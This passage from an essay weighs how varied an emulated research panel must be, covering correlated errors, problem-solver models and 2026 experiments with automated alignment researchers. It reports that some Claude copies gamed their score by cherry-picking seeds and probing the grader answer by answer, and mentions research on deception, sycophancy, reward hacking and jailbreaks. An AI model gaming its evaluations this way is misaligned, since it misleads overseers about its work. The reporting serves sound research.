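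Correlated errors can also make a unanimous yes weaker evidence for a proposal than a yes with some dissent. In Li and Hai's model, this can happen when the members' errors are more strongly correlated on bad proposals than on good ones. Errors could follow this pattern if bad proposals tend to rely on an assumption that the whole panel accepts.

### Panels chosen by track record

If people have a record of past accuracy, a project can average the judgments of only the most accurate. Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick tested this in *The Wisdom of Select Crowds* (2014), using simulations and 90 data sets. Panels of five chosen by track record judged very accurately under a wide range of conditions. Olsson and Loveday report that the study's best panel sizes ranged from about five to thirteen, and that its practical advice was to use the top five.

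*The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, an earlier manuscript by Mannes, Soll and Larrick, gives figures for part of the data. In 40 sets of laboratory estimates, averaging everybody produced 37% less error than the average participant. Relying on the person with the best record so far produced 25% less, and averaging the two to ten people with the best records produced 42% less. Among professional economists, the reductions were 21%, 10% and 24%. The economists probably gained less from averaging because they work from the same data and similar theories. By the formula above, a 21% reduction among a few dozen equally skilled people would imply a correlation of roughly 0.6 between their errors. Averaging the whole group would then reduce error by less than averaging two economists whose errors were independent.

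The single best past performer is an unreliable choice because past success is partly luck. Sung Won Sohn was the most accurate of about 50 economists surveyed by the *Wall Street Journal* in the second half of 2005, but his forecasts for the following six months ranked 34th for economic growth and 32nd for inflation. A panel of five is less risky because the project only has to identify some of the better people. It still needs a proper track record to choose them, since no small panel beat the average of everybody when Mannes and colleagues ranked the laboratory participants on their latest answer alone.

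Ranking people one at a time also ignores whether they duplicate each other's judgments. *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* scores each person by how much they improve the group's forecast. In a study of 1,233 people forecasting almost 200 current events, weighting people by this score worked better than weighting them by individual accuracy.

Olsson and Loveday took the idea further with American and European economic forecasts. Starting with the whole group, they repeatedly removed the person whose departure most reduced its past error, until no removal helped. The remaining panels averaged about ten members and had 26% less squared error than the whole group on the next forecast. Panels picked by individual ranking had at most 16% less. That comparison is a little unfair to ranking, because their version usually chose only two or three people, fewer than the recommended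 five. The comparison with building a panel up from the best individual is more telling. That process usually stopped after one or two people, and the resulting panels had only 14% less error than the whole group. Anyone who starts with a favourite researcher and then looks for suitable colleagues could easily make the same mistake.

### Thirty-two AI judges

The clearest recent evidence comes from AI models, which can easily be tested on thousands of questions. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) gave 32 language models 1,000 questions on each of three tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had already answered each question. With the most common human answer taken as correct, the 32 models together were worth only about two independent votes on each task, which corresponds to an error correlation of between 0.43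 and 0.49.

The researchers also measured how well the models reproduced the full spread of human answers, including disagreements. On this measure, the 32 models together did as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people, depending on the task. Adding any number of similar models would raise this to at most 2.4 to 4.0 people.

Choosing different models helped more than adding models. Li and colleagues examined every possible panel of five and of seven on these three tasks and a fourth, spotting toxic comments. For both panel sizes on all four tasks, they could start with the most accurate individual models, swap out at most two, and get a panel that was 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate and made more varied errors. Their measure of variety, the number of independent people whose answers would vary as much, rose by 25% to 56%. The models they removed ranked between first and sixth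 for individual accuracy and the replacements between 15th and 32nd, but the panels improved because the strong models had been duplicating each other.

Some of the accuracy gains are probably luck. The researchers used the same 1,000 questions to pick the winning panels from thousands of candidates and to measure those panels' accuracy, and a gain of 0.1 points is one extra correct answer. But even no gain would be striking, because it would mean that a panel can replace two of its best members with models from the bottom half of the ranking without losing accuracy.

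Adding variety doesn't reliably make a panel more accurate, either. Li and colleagues constructed a panel with a 14% higher variety score than another, but its squared error was 25% higher, even though the individual members were equally accurate. A project should therefore check whether a new member makes the panel more accurate, and treat variety as a clue about where to look for new members.

These results apply only partly to emulated researchers. The models answered short questions, and their errors may be correlated for different reasons than people's errors are. A panel of language-model imitations could have both kinds of correlation, because its members might share a base model as well as a profession.

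### Research questions without an answer key

All of these methods need scored answers. A project can calculate an economist's error once the government publishes the inflation figure, but nobody can yet score a researcher's opinion on whether a certain approach would control a superhuman AI. By the time the answer is known, it may be too late to change the panel. Without scores, the project can see how often two researchers disagree but can't calculate the correlation between their errors, because two people who always agree may both be right or both be wrong.

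A short record is little help in deciding how many people to choose. Suppose two researchers have each answered 30 scored questions and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. The true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 0.6. If it is 0.6 across the panel, even a large panel reduces error less than two independent people would. If it is zero, every new member counts as another independent person.

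Some research questions don't have a correct answer in the sense the theorems require. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe the existence of an objectively correct alternative as the main metaphysical assumption behind jury theorems. This assumption fits the question of whether a proof contains an error well, but it fits the question of whether a research programme is worth five years of work badly, because that answer depends on what else the project could do and how much risk it will accept.

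Averaging is also the wrong model for much of what researchers do. If one member finds a flaw in a proof and can show it to the others, the project should accept the correction however many people missed it. Suppose each reviewer independently has a 20% chance of finding the flaw. Three reviewers will find it 49% of the time and twelve 93% of the time, so the later members are still valuable. Something similar may apply to new ideas, where a single success can matter more than the average attempt. For tasks like these, the effective number understates what another person adds.

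The formulas also assume that everyone on the panel is honest. A dishonest member can have an excellent record and still lie on the question that matters most, so a good track record doesn't replace vetting.

The project could at least score the panel on questions that will soon have answers, such as how a planned experiment will turn out. Emulations could answer thousands of these questions quickly, while a living researcher would get tired or bored after a few dozen. A thousand scored questions would reduce the uncertainty around a correlation of 0.3 to about 0.06 in either direction. But near-term questions may be the wrong ones. Two researchers from opposing schools might predict next month's experiments almost identically and disagree completely about what will happen when AI systems become much more capable. Their measured correlation would then be high, and a project that relied on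 it would discard one of them as a duplicate.

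## Whether varied researchers discover more

Research is also a search for ideas, and one success may be enough, as it is when reviewers look for a flaw in a proof. Suppose ten researchers each have a 10% chance of solving a problem. If they fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that at least one solves it is 65%. If they think so much alike that they succeed or fail together, the chance is still 10%. Variety can therefore be more useful when searching for a solution than when averaging estimates, provided people recognise the solution once somebody finds it.

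### Problem solvers on a ring

The best-known case for choosing varied people over the best people is Hong and Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). Their computer model is a ring of 2,000 points. Each point is a possible solution, and its height, a random number between 0 and 100, is the solution's quality.

A problem solver in the model consists of three step sizes between 1 and 12, in a fixed order. For example, a solver with steps of 1, 4 and 11 that starts at point 194 first checks point 195 and moves there if it is higher. It does the same with the point 4 places ahead of its current position, then the point 11 places ahead, and then returns to steps of 1. It stops when none of the three steps leads to a higher point. The solver's ability is the average height at which it stops, across all possible starting points.

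In a team, the first solver searches until it gets stuck, the second continues from there, and the search goes round the team until no member can improve on the current point. Hong and Page ranked all 1,320 possible solvers by ability and compared a team of the ten best with a team of ten picked at random. The individuals differed little. In a typical run, the best scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3. But over 50 runs, the team of the ten best averaged 92.6, while the random team averaged 94.5. With steps of up to 20, the gap widened, and the best team averaged 93.5 against the random team's 96.1. With twenty members per team and steps of up to 12, the gap narrowed, and the averages were 93.8 for the best team and 94.7 for the random one.

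The random team wins because the best solvers resemble each other. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated the experiment with teams of nine, and the random team won 97.6% of 1,000 runs. On one ring, the nine best solvers had only five step sizes between them, and all nine used steps of 4 and 12. Nine random solvers would have about eleven of the twelve step sizes. A team gets stuck wherever none of its steps leads higher, which is about one point in six with five step sizes and one in twelve with eleven.

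### What the critics found

Hong and Page also offered a theorem. It assumes that no solver always finds the best solution alone, that whenever one solver gets stuck another can make progress, and that one solver is better than all the rest. Under these assumptions, a large enough random team will beat an equally large team of top performers drawn from a much larger crowd.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argues that the theorem is false as stated, because it needs the further assumption that no two solutions are equally good, and that it is trivial with that assumption added. She imagines six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws pick a random team that almost certainly includes all six. Ten thousand throws pick a crowd whose best fifty members are all copies of the top solver. In the model, fifty copies achieve no more than one,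 so the random team wins because it includes the top solver and the other five as well. Romaniega (2023) argues that the political theorist Hélène Landemore misstated the theorem's assumptions in an argument based on it.

Thompson points out that an employer could apply the theorem only by making many clones of each applicant. A project that emulates researchers could do this, but its copies could divide up the work, which the model rules out, so the theorem doesn't fit such a project either.

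Thompson reproduced the ring results too, but denied that variety caused them. Hong and Page had measured how much two solvers differ by comparing their steps position by position. When Thompson built teams with the highest possible score on this measure, they did worse than the median random team, so she credited randomness instead. Grim and colleagues have a better explanation. The measure treats a solver with steps of 1, 2 and 3 as completely different from one with steps of 3, 1 and 2, although the two can reach almost the same places. Teams that covered as many step sizes as possible beat the random teams. Daniel Singer, a co-author, defended this explanation in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019). It suggests asking which methods a panel's members know between them, since two researchers who argue constantly may still know the same few methods.

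The more serious problem is that solvers that do well on one random ring are no more likely than others to do well on the next, so Grim and colleagues suggest calling the top performers the luckiest rather than the best. Real experts can usually repeat their success on related problems. To model this, Grim and colleagues smoothed the ring by setting random heights only at some points and drawing straight lines between them. When the random points were more than about four places apart on average, the best performers beat the random team, though only slightly (0.760 against 0.756 in one case). Ability also carried over from one smooth ring to another.

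Random teams regained their lead when solvers could take longer steps. At an average spacing of eight, for example, they won once the maximum step was 24. Smaller teams also favoured the top performers. If a project can emulate only three researchers, this model therefore offers little support for passing over the three strongest candidates.

*Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, another replication, concludes that Hong and Page's models can't provide reliable evidence of when diversity beats ability. That seems right, because the differences are only a few per cent and change sign depending on settings that nobody knows how to measure for a real field. The ring does explain why picking a team from a ranked list can make it redundant. But it can't be used to work out how much ability a project should give up for variety, and it doesn't allow for a member who lies about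 the height of a point.

### Dividing people between approaches

Philosophers of science have asked how many people should work on each approach to a problem, a question Philip Kitcher posed formally in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). Suppose ten researchers can choose between two approaches. The favourite has at most a 60% chance of success, however many people join it, and the long shot has at most 30%. On either approach, the first researcher contributes half of that maximum, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. If all ten join the favourite, they have a 60% chance of solving the problem. If four of them switch to the long shot, the chance that at least one approach succeeds is 71%.

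Ten sensible people who each ask which approach is more likely to work will all choose the favourite. Kitcher observed that less noble motives can spread them out. Suppose everybody on a successful approach shares a prize equally. One of eight people on the favourite can expect about 7.5% of a prize, but would expect 8.8% as the third person on the long shot. If everyone in this example acts on ambition, seven end up on the favourite and three on the long shot, which gives a 70% chance of success.

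An emulation project wouldn't need to rely on ambition, because it could assign four copies of one researcher to the long shot. It also wouldn't need a second researcher, as long as the first can do good work on an approach they wouldn't have chosen.

Kevin Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) simulates scientists who repeatedly choose between two methods with unknown success rates. Each scientist uses whichever method currently looks better, then revises that opinion based on their own results and those of their contacts. A run of bad luck can persuade everyone to abandon the better method, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. Zollman's historical example is research on stomach ulcers. After a large study in 1954 failed to find bacteria in the stomach, researchers largely dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. In the 1980s,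 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived the idea, which turned out to be correct.

Limiting how many colleagues each scientist hears from makes this mistake less likely, because one misleading result no longer reaches everybody at once. Making the scientists stubborn also helps, but doing both makes the group perform worse, because its members stay divided long after the evidence should have settled the matter. Variety helps while a group is still gathering evidence, but later it hinders the group. A 2023 review, *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, extends this idea from scientific communities to problem-solving groups in general.

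How long a group stays varied depends on what its members share and how they respond to it. In the simulations in *Better than best* (Wu, 2024), groups whose members each switched to a randomly chosen better solution could outperform groups whose members always copied the best one. Gomez and Lazer (2019), in *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*, found that people with different abilities should work side by side, but that people with similar knowledge should stay together. Separate clusters preserve different knowledge in the group as a whole, which helps in the long run. According to *Can Scientific Communities Profit from Evaluative Diversity?* (Michelini and Osorio), scientists with different standards gain a great deal by sharing every approach they have explored, including those they thought worthless. Living researchers rarely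 write up their failures, but emulated researchers could easily keep such a record.

### Nine copies with different starting points

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published in April 2026 by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports an experiment that resembles Kitcher's problem, with AI systems doing real research. The team, which worked partly through a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, gave nine copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.6 the task of training a strong AI model as well as possible using labels from a weaker one. The weaker model often labels the training examples wrongly. The task is a small-scale version of people supervising AI systems smarter than they are.

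A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it would have with correct labels. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. The nine copies reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. They proposed ideas, ran their own experiments, and shared findings and code on a forum.

The experimenters gave each copy a different, deliberately vague starting point. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes one copy that was advised to use tools that examine a model's inner workings, and another that was advised to change how much weight each training example receives. A second team of nine worked without starting points, and its members quickly settled on similar ideas, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The first team scored more than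 four times as much as the humans, and the second scored almost three times as much.

To track the variety of ideas, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every proposal into one of eleven families. They then calculated the Shannon entropy, which is 0 bits when all nine copies work in one family and about 3.2 bits when each works in a different one. Entropy collapsed in the team without starting points but not in the team with them.

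All the variety in this experiment came from instructions to copies of a single system. A sentence or two was enough to move a copy away from its usual first idea, which counts against the claim that a new view requires a new person. But somebody had to write those sentences, and people can only suggest directions they have thought of. During development, the experimenters also had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas in advance, but this worked much worse. The pool leaned heavily towards self-training, and many ideas that sounded principled failed when the copies tried them.

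The comparison between the two teams has a serious weakness because there was only one team of each kind. Members of a team read each other's findings, so nine copies aren't nine independent trials. Some copies also got high scores by cheating. They trained the same method with many random seeds and kept the luckiest result, or changed one answer at a time and watched the score to learn which answer was correct. The experimenters disqualified the cheating they detected. The best method still worked on mathematics and computer code, scoring 0.94 and 0.47, but the second best made the results on code worse. The experimenters detected no benefit when they tried one of the top methods on a full-size commercial model.

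### Five human ideas for five AI researchers

The August experiment tested variety more carefully and didn't find a benefit. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied ten faults in small language models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth). For each fault, five copies of the newer Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours inventing training methods. Each method had about half an hour of training time on one chip. Its score was how much of the gap between the original model and perfect behaviour it closed, combined across three to five tests. The winning methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored).

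Chen and colleagues report that the breadth of ideas did not correlate with performance. Across the ten faults, breadth stayed roughly flat or declined slightly while the score improved. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the score is the best so far, which can never go down. In any successful run, it would have risen while breadth stayed flat, whether or not breadth was helping. In the same data, teams reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run, before most of them had narrowed to a single approach. But that doesn't prove that breadth helped, since early improvements are usually the easiest.

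A separate trial is much more informative. Chen and colleagues paid 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety to propose training methods, allowing up to eight hours for each. Seven of the proposals dealt with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests. The experimenters then had three kinds of team, each made up of five AI researchers, work on jailbreaks, and ran each kind seven times. The first kind had no human proposal, the second started from a single shared proposal, and in the third each researcher started from a different one.

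The three kinds of team performed about equally well, and those without any human proposal finished slightly ahead. Five different proposals widened the search at first, to an entropy of 1.9 bits compared with 1.5 for a shared proposal, but that advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team had fallen to around 0.4 bits, out of a possible 3. Across all seven faults for which people had made proposals, 30 runs that began with one human idea did no better than 30 that began without one.

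### Why the two experiments disagree

The experiments differed in too many ways for anyone to isolate one cause.

| | April | August jailbreak trial |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 | Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Varied starting points | Vague directions | Complete methods written by different people |
| Help available to every team | Code for earlier methods | A survey of the research literature |
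| What members shared | Findings and code | Findings, code and a ranking by score |
| Teams of each kind | One | Seven |
| Did the variety last? | Yes | No, it was gone after about 20 methods |
| Effect on the score | Large improvement | None detected |

The most important difference is probably that the variety lasted in April but not in August. A vague direction leaves an AI researcher free to abandon a bad idea and try another of the same general kind, whereas a complete method can simply fail. In August, the AI researchers were told to implement the human proposal first, but they could drop it if something else clearly worked better. They could also see a ranking of everybody's results and copy the leader's code, a behaviour that did worse in Wu's simulations. The August trial therefore tested a varied start, and it provides little evidence about a team whose members keep working in different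 ways.

Sharing may still have been worthwhile. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum and ranking from a run on sycophancy, the best score fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, whereas one might expect the opposite from Zollman's model. However, they tried each arrangement only once for this comparison, and repeated runs of the same arrangement differed by more than 6.2 percentage points.

The human proposals may also have been less varied than they looked. The experts who wrote them had all published on at least one of the ten faults, and the AI researchers had surveyed the same literature. For deception, the best human idea and the best AI method both centered on training the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure. AI judges scored the novelty of the human proposals at 36 out of 100 for sycophancy and 41 for power seeking, slightly below the winning AI methods at 39 and 42.

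Chen and colleagues also tried requiring novelty by rejecting any proposal that an AI judge found too predictable. On the main tests, the resulting methods did at least as well as the usual ones. In longer simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the novel method was much safer for power seeking but worse for sycophancy. There was only one run for each fault, so these results show only that a less predictable method can work better, and that a good score on the main tests may not reveal whether it does.

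In both experiments, every member of a team was the same general model rather than an imitation of a particular person, with the same habits and no career invested in any approach. A faithful emulation of a researcher who has defended an unpopular method for twenty years might ignore the ranking and keep using that method. That could preserve variety for longer than an instruction does, or it could produce the excessive stubbornness that Zollman warned about.

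### Discoveries that nobody can score

On Hong and Page's ring, everyone agrees which of two points is higher. The AI researchers in both experiments also had a score that showed whether an idea had worked. But in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that much of alignment research involves tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Such tasks include deciding what an honesty test on today's AI implies about a more powerful successor, and deciding which lines of research deserve more effort.

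Shared assumptions also matter when combining evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each support the claim that a new AI system is not secretly pursuing its own goals. If each paper had a one-in-three chance of being wrong and the errors were independent, all ten would be wrong about once in 59,000 times. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being false in a way that undermines them, all ten will fail at least 10% of the time. Someone who overlooked the shared theory would be far too confident in the claim, even if the uncertainty stated in each paper were correct.

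They expect such mistakes to be harder to catch when AI systems do the research. Training an AI on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Copies of a model also share training data and internal parameters, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. In most sciences, further experiments eventually correct errors, but an overconfident safety assessment could lead people to release a dangerous system before anyone discovers the error. Bowkis and colleagues think carefully selecting and training the human judges would help, though probably not enough. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to this kind of research.

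When no score measures how good a new idea is, the idea is useful to a panel only if enough members recognise its value. The April experiment suggests that a project can get copies to work in different directions by telling them to. It is less clear that instructions can make them judge the results differently. A copy can spend a month developing a theory it doubts, but when the copies decide whether the theory is right, they all share the same sense of what makes an argument convincing. Different people may therefore be needed more for judging ideas than for generating them, although neither experiment tested this.

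Different people can share a mistaken standard too. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether, despite a lack of evidence for it. A panel of leading physicists from 1880 would have disagreed about many things, but probably not about the aether. Physicists abandoned the idea only after Albert Michelson and Edward Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of relativity in 1905.

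## Whether different people stay different once emulated

Choosing people who judge ideas differently helps a project only if their emulations still do. So far, researchers can test this only on language-model imitations, and they have mostly tested imitations of ordinary people answering surveys. These imitations tend to give answers that would be plausible for almost anyone, with a slight lean towards the person being imitated.

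### Accurate answers, faint individuals

In this research, a digital twin is a language model that receives a lot of information about one real person and then answers new questions as that person would. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 studies, run mainly from Columbia University, whose measures the researchers registered in advance. To make each twin, they prompted GPT-4.1 with one person's answers to more than 500 questions on demographics, personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences. The real people and their twins then answered the same new questions, which gave 164 outcomes to compare, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job.

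Accuracy in these studies depends on how far the twin's answer is from the person's. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by a sixth of the scale and scores 0.833. Peng and colleagues also calculated a correlation across people for each outcome, which shows whether people who gave higher answers had twins that also gave higher answers.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Average correlation with the real people |
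|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The model was barely more accurate with the full record than with no information, and the difference between the full record and the demographic facts could easily be chance. The correlation improved more, but at 0.2 it is still weak, about the same as that between height and intelligence.

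Accuracy looks high because most people's answers are close to the average. If half of all people answer 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, a quarter answer 3 and a quarter answer 5, a program that always answers 4 is off by half a point on average. It scores 0.917 without distinguishing between people. The twins had a milder version of this problem. Their answers varied less than the real people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer to the answers of the model given no information about the person (0.175 of the scale away) than to those of the person they were imitating (0.252).

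Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, measured how much individuality is lost in emulation. They subtracted the average answer to each question, leaving each person's deviation from it. Some of this deviation is noise, because people don't always answer the same way twice. In one data set, about 2,000 people answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61% of the variation in their deviations persisted. Most of the persistent part was specific to particular questions, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes cilantro. The language model recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58%.

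Ahn and colleagues also found, in all four data sets they examined, that predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the language model. A panel depends on the differences between its members, which the model misses. Two alignment researchers probably agree about most things, and a project would choose both because they disagree about a few questions.

A panel could show a realistic amount of disagreement even if its members held one another's views. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, point out that shuffling simulated answers among the people leaves the average and spread unchanged. In their tests, digital twins could reproduce average effects while providing little information about which individuals differed from the average. Shuffled views might still be useful for generating ideas, but the effort spent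 choosing particular people for their judgment would be wasted.

### What a two-hour interview adds

The most favourable evidence comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). The team has since revised the study using a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their life stories and opinions, and the participants also filled in surveys. The model then predicted their answers to held-out questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

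With demographic facts alone, the model chose the right answer 60.4% of the time, hardly better than always picking the most common answer (59.3%). With the interview and surveys, it reached 72.8%. When the participants answered again two weeks later, they matched their first answers 79.5% of the time, so the imitations based on interviews and surveys covered about two-thirds of the gap between 59.3% and 79.5%. In a check on 200 participants, these imitations also agreed with the person they imitated more often (73%) than with a version of the model given no information about that person (64%). Imitations based on demographics agreed with the person less often (61%) than with that version of the model (75%).

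Emulating people therefore doesn't have to erase their individuality. The newer model may partly explain the better result, but the questions probably matter too. The General Social Survey asks about politics, religion and family, which people discuss when they tell their life story. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contained the answer to about one scored question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. Ahn and colleagues found a similar difference between questions. Their model's predictions of question-specific differences accounted for 13.4% of the variation in people's deviations on questions about support for policies, but only 0.4% on the other questions, where people's lasting differences were almost as large.

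The interviews didn't help at all with economic games played for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. The imitations were no more accurate in these games than a prediction that everybody would make the average choice. An interview records how people describe themselves, which may be a poor guide to what they do when being honest or generous means giving something up. More hours of interviews may therefore not show how an emulated researcher would handle temptation.

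### Imitations of scientists

Only a few experiments have imitated researchers using their papers rather than surveys. *MirrorMind* (2025) describes a system that imitated 200 scientists, using 30 to 60 publications for each. The system stores passages from the papers, summaries of how the author's interests changed, and a map of the author's main concepts and style of reasoning. To test it, the developers gave it an author's recent papers and asked which of ten summaries described the author's next one. It chose correctly 49% of the time with one language model and 52% with another. Without the memory system, the same models scored 37% and 42%, compared with 10% for random guessing.

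The advantage shrank in a harder test, which used the keywords of the next paper and took the wrong options from the same journals or from works the author had cited. MirrorMind scored 53% with one model and 55% with another, against 49% and 52% without the memory. On 151 questions, that is six and four more correct answers. Most of the success seems to come from information about how the field moves rather than how the person thinks. Even a perfect score would show only that the system can predict what a scientist will work on, and two researchers may both write about honesty tests next year but draw opposite conclusions from them.

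MirrorMind also tested something close to a panel. For hard questions that crossed disciplines, imitations of relevant scientists each proposed a plan, and the system merged the plans and gave them to another model. That model answered six of 50 questions correctly, compared with three when it worked without any plan, so planning itself could explain the gain.

*DeepConnect* (2026) describes a tool that imitates a researcher, using the abstracts of their papers, so that a potential collaborator can rehearse a first conversation. The tool instructs the model to rely only on the published record and to say when a topic falls outside it. This is sensible for a rehearsal, but a panel of emulated researchers would need to give opinions on topics their published work doesn't cover.

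One researcher who works on imitating individuals runs a replica of himself based on 8 MB of his own text. Software splits the text into pieces that fit into the language model Gemini 2.5 and combines the results into one answer. He uses the replica to suggest and criticise ideas, prepare data and moderate his research group's chat, and it helped design the software it now runs on. He says its answers sometimes reflect how he thinks, not just how he writes. But he is judging a copy of himself, and he knows which answers came from it. A sceptic in the same discussion replied that a model trained to talk like someone still makes things up, gets distracted and fails to learn from experience, as language models generally do. Newer models have less trouble with long tasks, but every member of a panel built on the same model would share whatever faults remain.

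### Many personas on one model

In *Prompting for Policy*, Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) of the Bank of Italy ran the nearest thing to a large simulated expert panel. They gave GPT-4o 2,368 short descriptions of economics experts and had it answer the European Central Bank's quarterly survey of forecasters as each expert, for 50 rounds between 2013 and 2025. The median forecast of the simulated panel was about as accurate as that of the human panel. But the model was just as accurate without the descriptions, and the simulated experts hardly disagreed. In a typical round, at least half of them gave the same forecast of the next year's inflation, and the standard deviation of their forecasts was 0.04 percentage points, compared with 0.24 among the human forecasters.

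Some of this sameness comes from the study's design. Every simulated expert received the same press release and economic figures, and Iadisernia and Camassa kept only descriptions that another model rated as neutral. The descriptions also portrayed types of expert, not real individuals with long records. Still, a project would be badly misled if it counted each of the 2,368 forecasts as a separate opinion.

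Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, call this loss of variety persona collapse. They invented 1,144 people with 26 attributes each, had eight language models each take a personality test as every invented person, and compared the results with those of 2,058 real people. The simulated people tended to bunch together, and increasing their number from 50 to 1,100 did little to close the gap with real people.

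The models that followed their instructions most faithfully had a different fault, exaggeration. The average gap in test scores between invented people with high and low levels of a trait was more than six standard deviations, and personality researchers would already call a gap of two huge. A panel with this fault could look very varied, but its imitation of a researcher known for pessimism might be pessimistic about every proposal, including the ones the real person would like. Xiao and colleagues tested mostly small and medium-sized models and none of the leading general-purpose commercial ones, so the exact figures may not apply to those.

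More description can even make simulated people more alike. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) started with people defined only by age and gender, then added details such as education and decision style. They recorded the model's internal activity while it answered as each person. In one large model, the average distance between two people's activity patterns fell by about 60% as the descriptions grew. This distance is only an indirect sign of how different the model's answers will be, but the answers also failed to reliably show disagreement between groups that disagreed strongly in real surveys.

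This seems to contradict Park and colleagues, whose imitations became more individual as they received more information. The results probably differ because an invented list of attributes gives the model little to work with except stereotypes, whereas an interview records what one person actually said. A researcher's collected writings are more like the interview, which gives some hope that emulated researchers would stay different.

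### What a shared base model costs

Different language models also make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families the same kind of sentence-comparison questions that Li, Yu and Li gave their 32 AI judges. The average error correlation between two models was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, about the same as the 32 were. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual weaknesses would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

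Across three such tasks, the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5 independent judges, while groups of ten human answers were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8. By the effective-number formula, the human figures imply an error correlation of roughly 0.1 to 0.2. However, the scoring favors people because it treats the most common human answer as correct, so it doesn't count mistakes that most people make.

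If the errors of twelve living researchers have a correlation of 0.3, and imitating them all on one base model raises it to 0.6, the panel would be worth 1.6 independent people instead of 2.8. Two of the living researchers would be worth 1.5, so vetting the other ten would have added almost nothing. Nobody has measured this correlation for imitations of different researchers. The true figure may be higher than 0.6, since Li and Hai found about that correlation between models from different families, and these imitations would share a base model.

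The harm from a rise in correlation depends on its cause. If each living researcher has an error variance of 1, with 0.3 from mistakes the whole field shares and 0.7 from the researcher's own, the average of all twelve has an error variance of 0.36.

One possibility is that imitation shrinks the personal part from 0.7 to 0.2 and changes nothing else. The correlation would then be 0.3/0.5, or 0.6, and the average of the twelve imitations would have a variance of 0.32. That is slightly better than the living panel, because imitation removes some of the personal quirks that averaging would otherwise have to cancel out. The simulated economists, who were accurate but nearly identical, may be an example.

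The other possibility is that the imitations keep their personal errors and the base model adds the same error to all of them, with a variance of 0.75. The correlation is again 0.6 (1.05/1.75), but the average of the twelve has a variance of 1.11, which is higher than that of one living researcher. The Columbia twins showed signs of both problems. They varied too little, and their average answer was typically about a third of a standard deviation away from the real people's average.

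Even the milder problem would damage a panel meant to catch what most people miss. The personal variation that shrinks includes a researcher's unusual opinion on a single question, right or wrong. The loss is greatest for the people furthest from the average, who may be the ones the project chose for variety.

A shared base model can also remove differences in what researchers know. Peng and colleagues found that twins tended to answer correctly the factual questions that their originals got wrong. Living researchers disagree partly because they have read different things, while imitations on the same base model all draw on the same training. The extra knowledge might make each imitation a better researcher than its original, but it also makes the imitations more alike.

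### Remedies that researchers have tried

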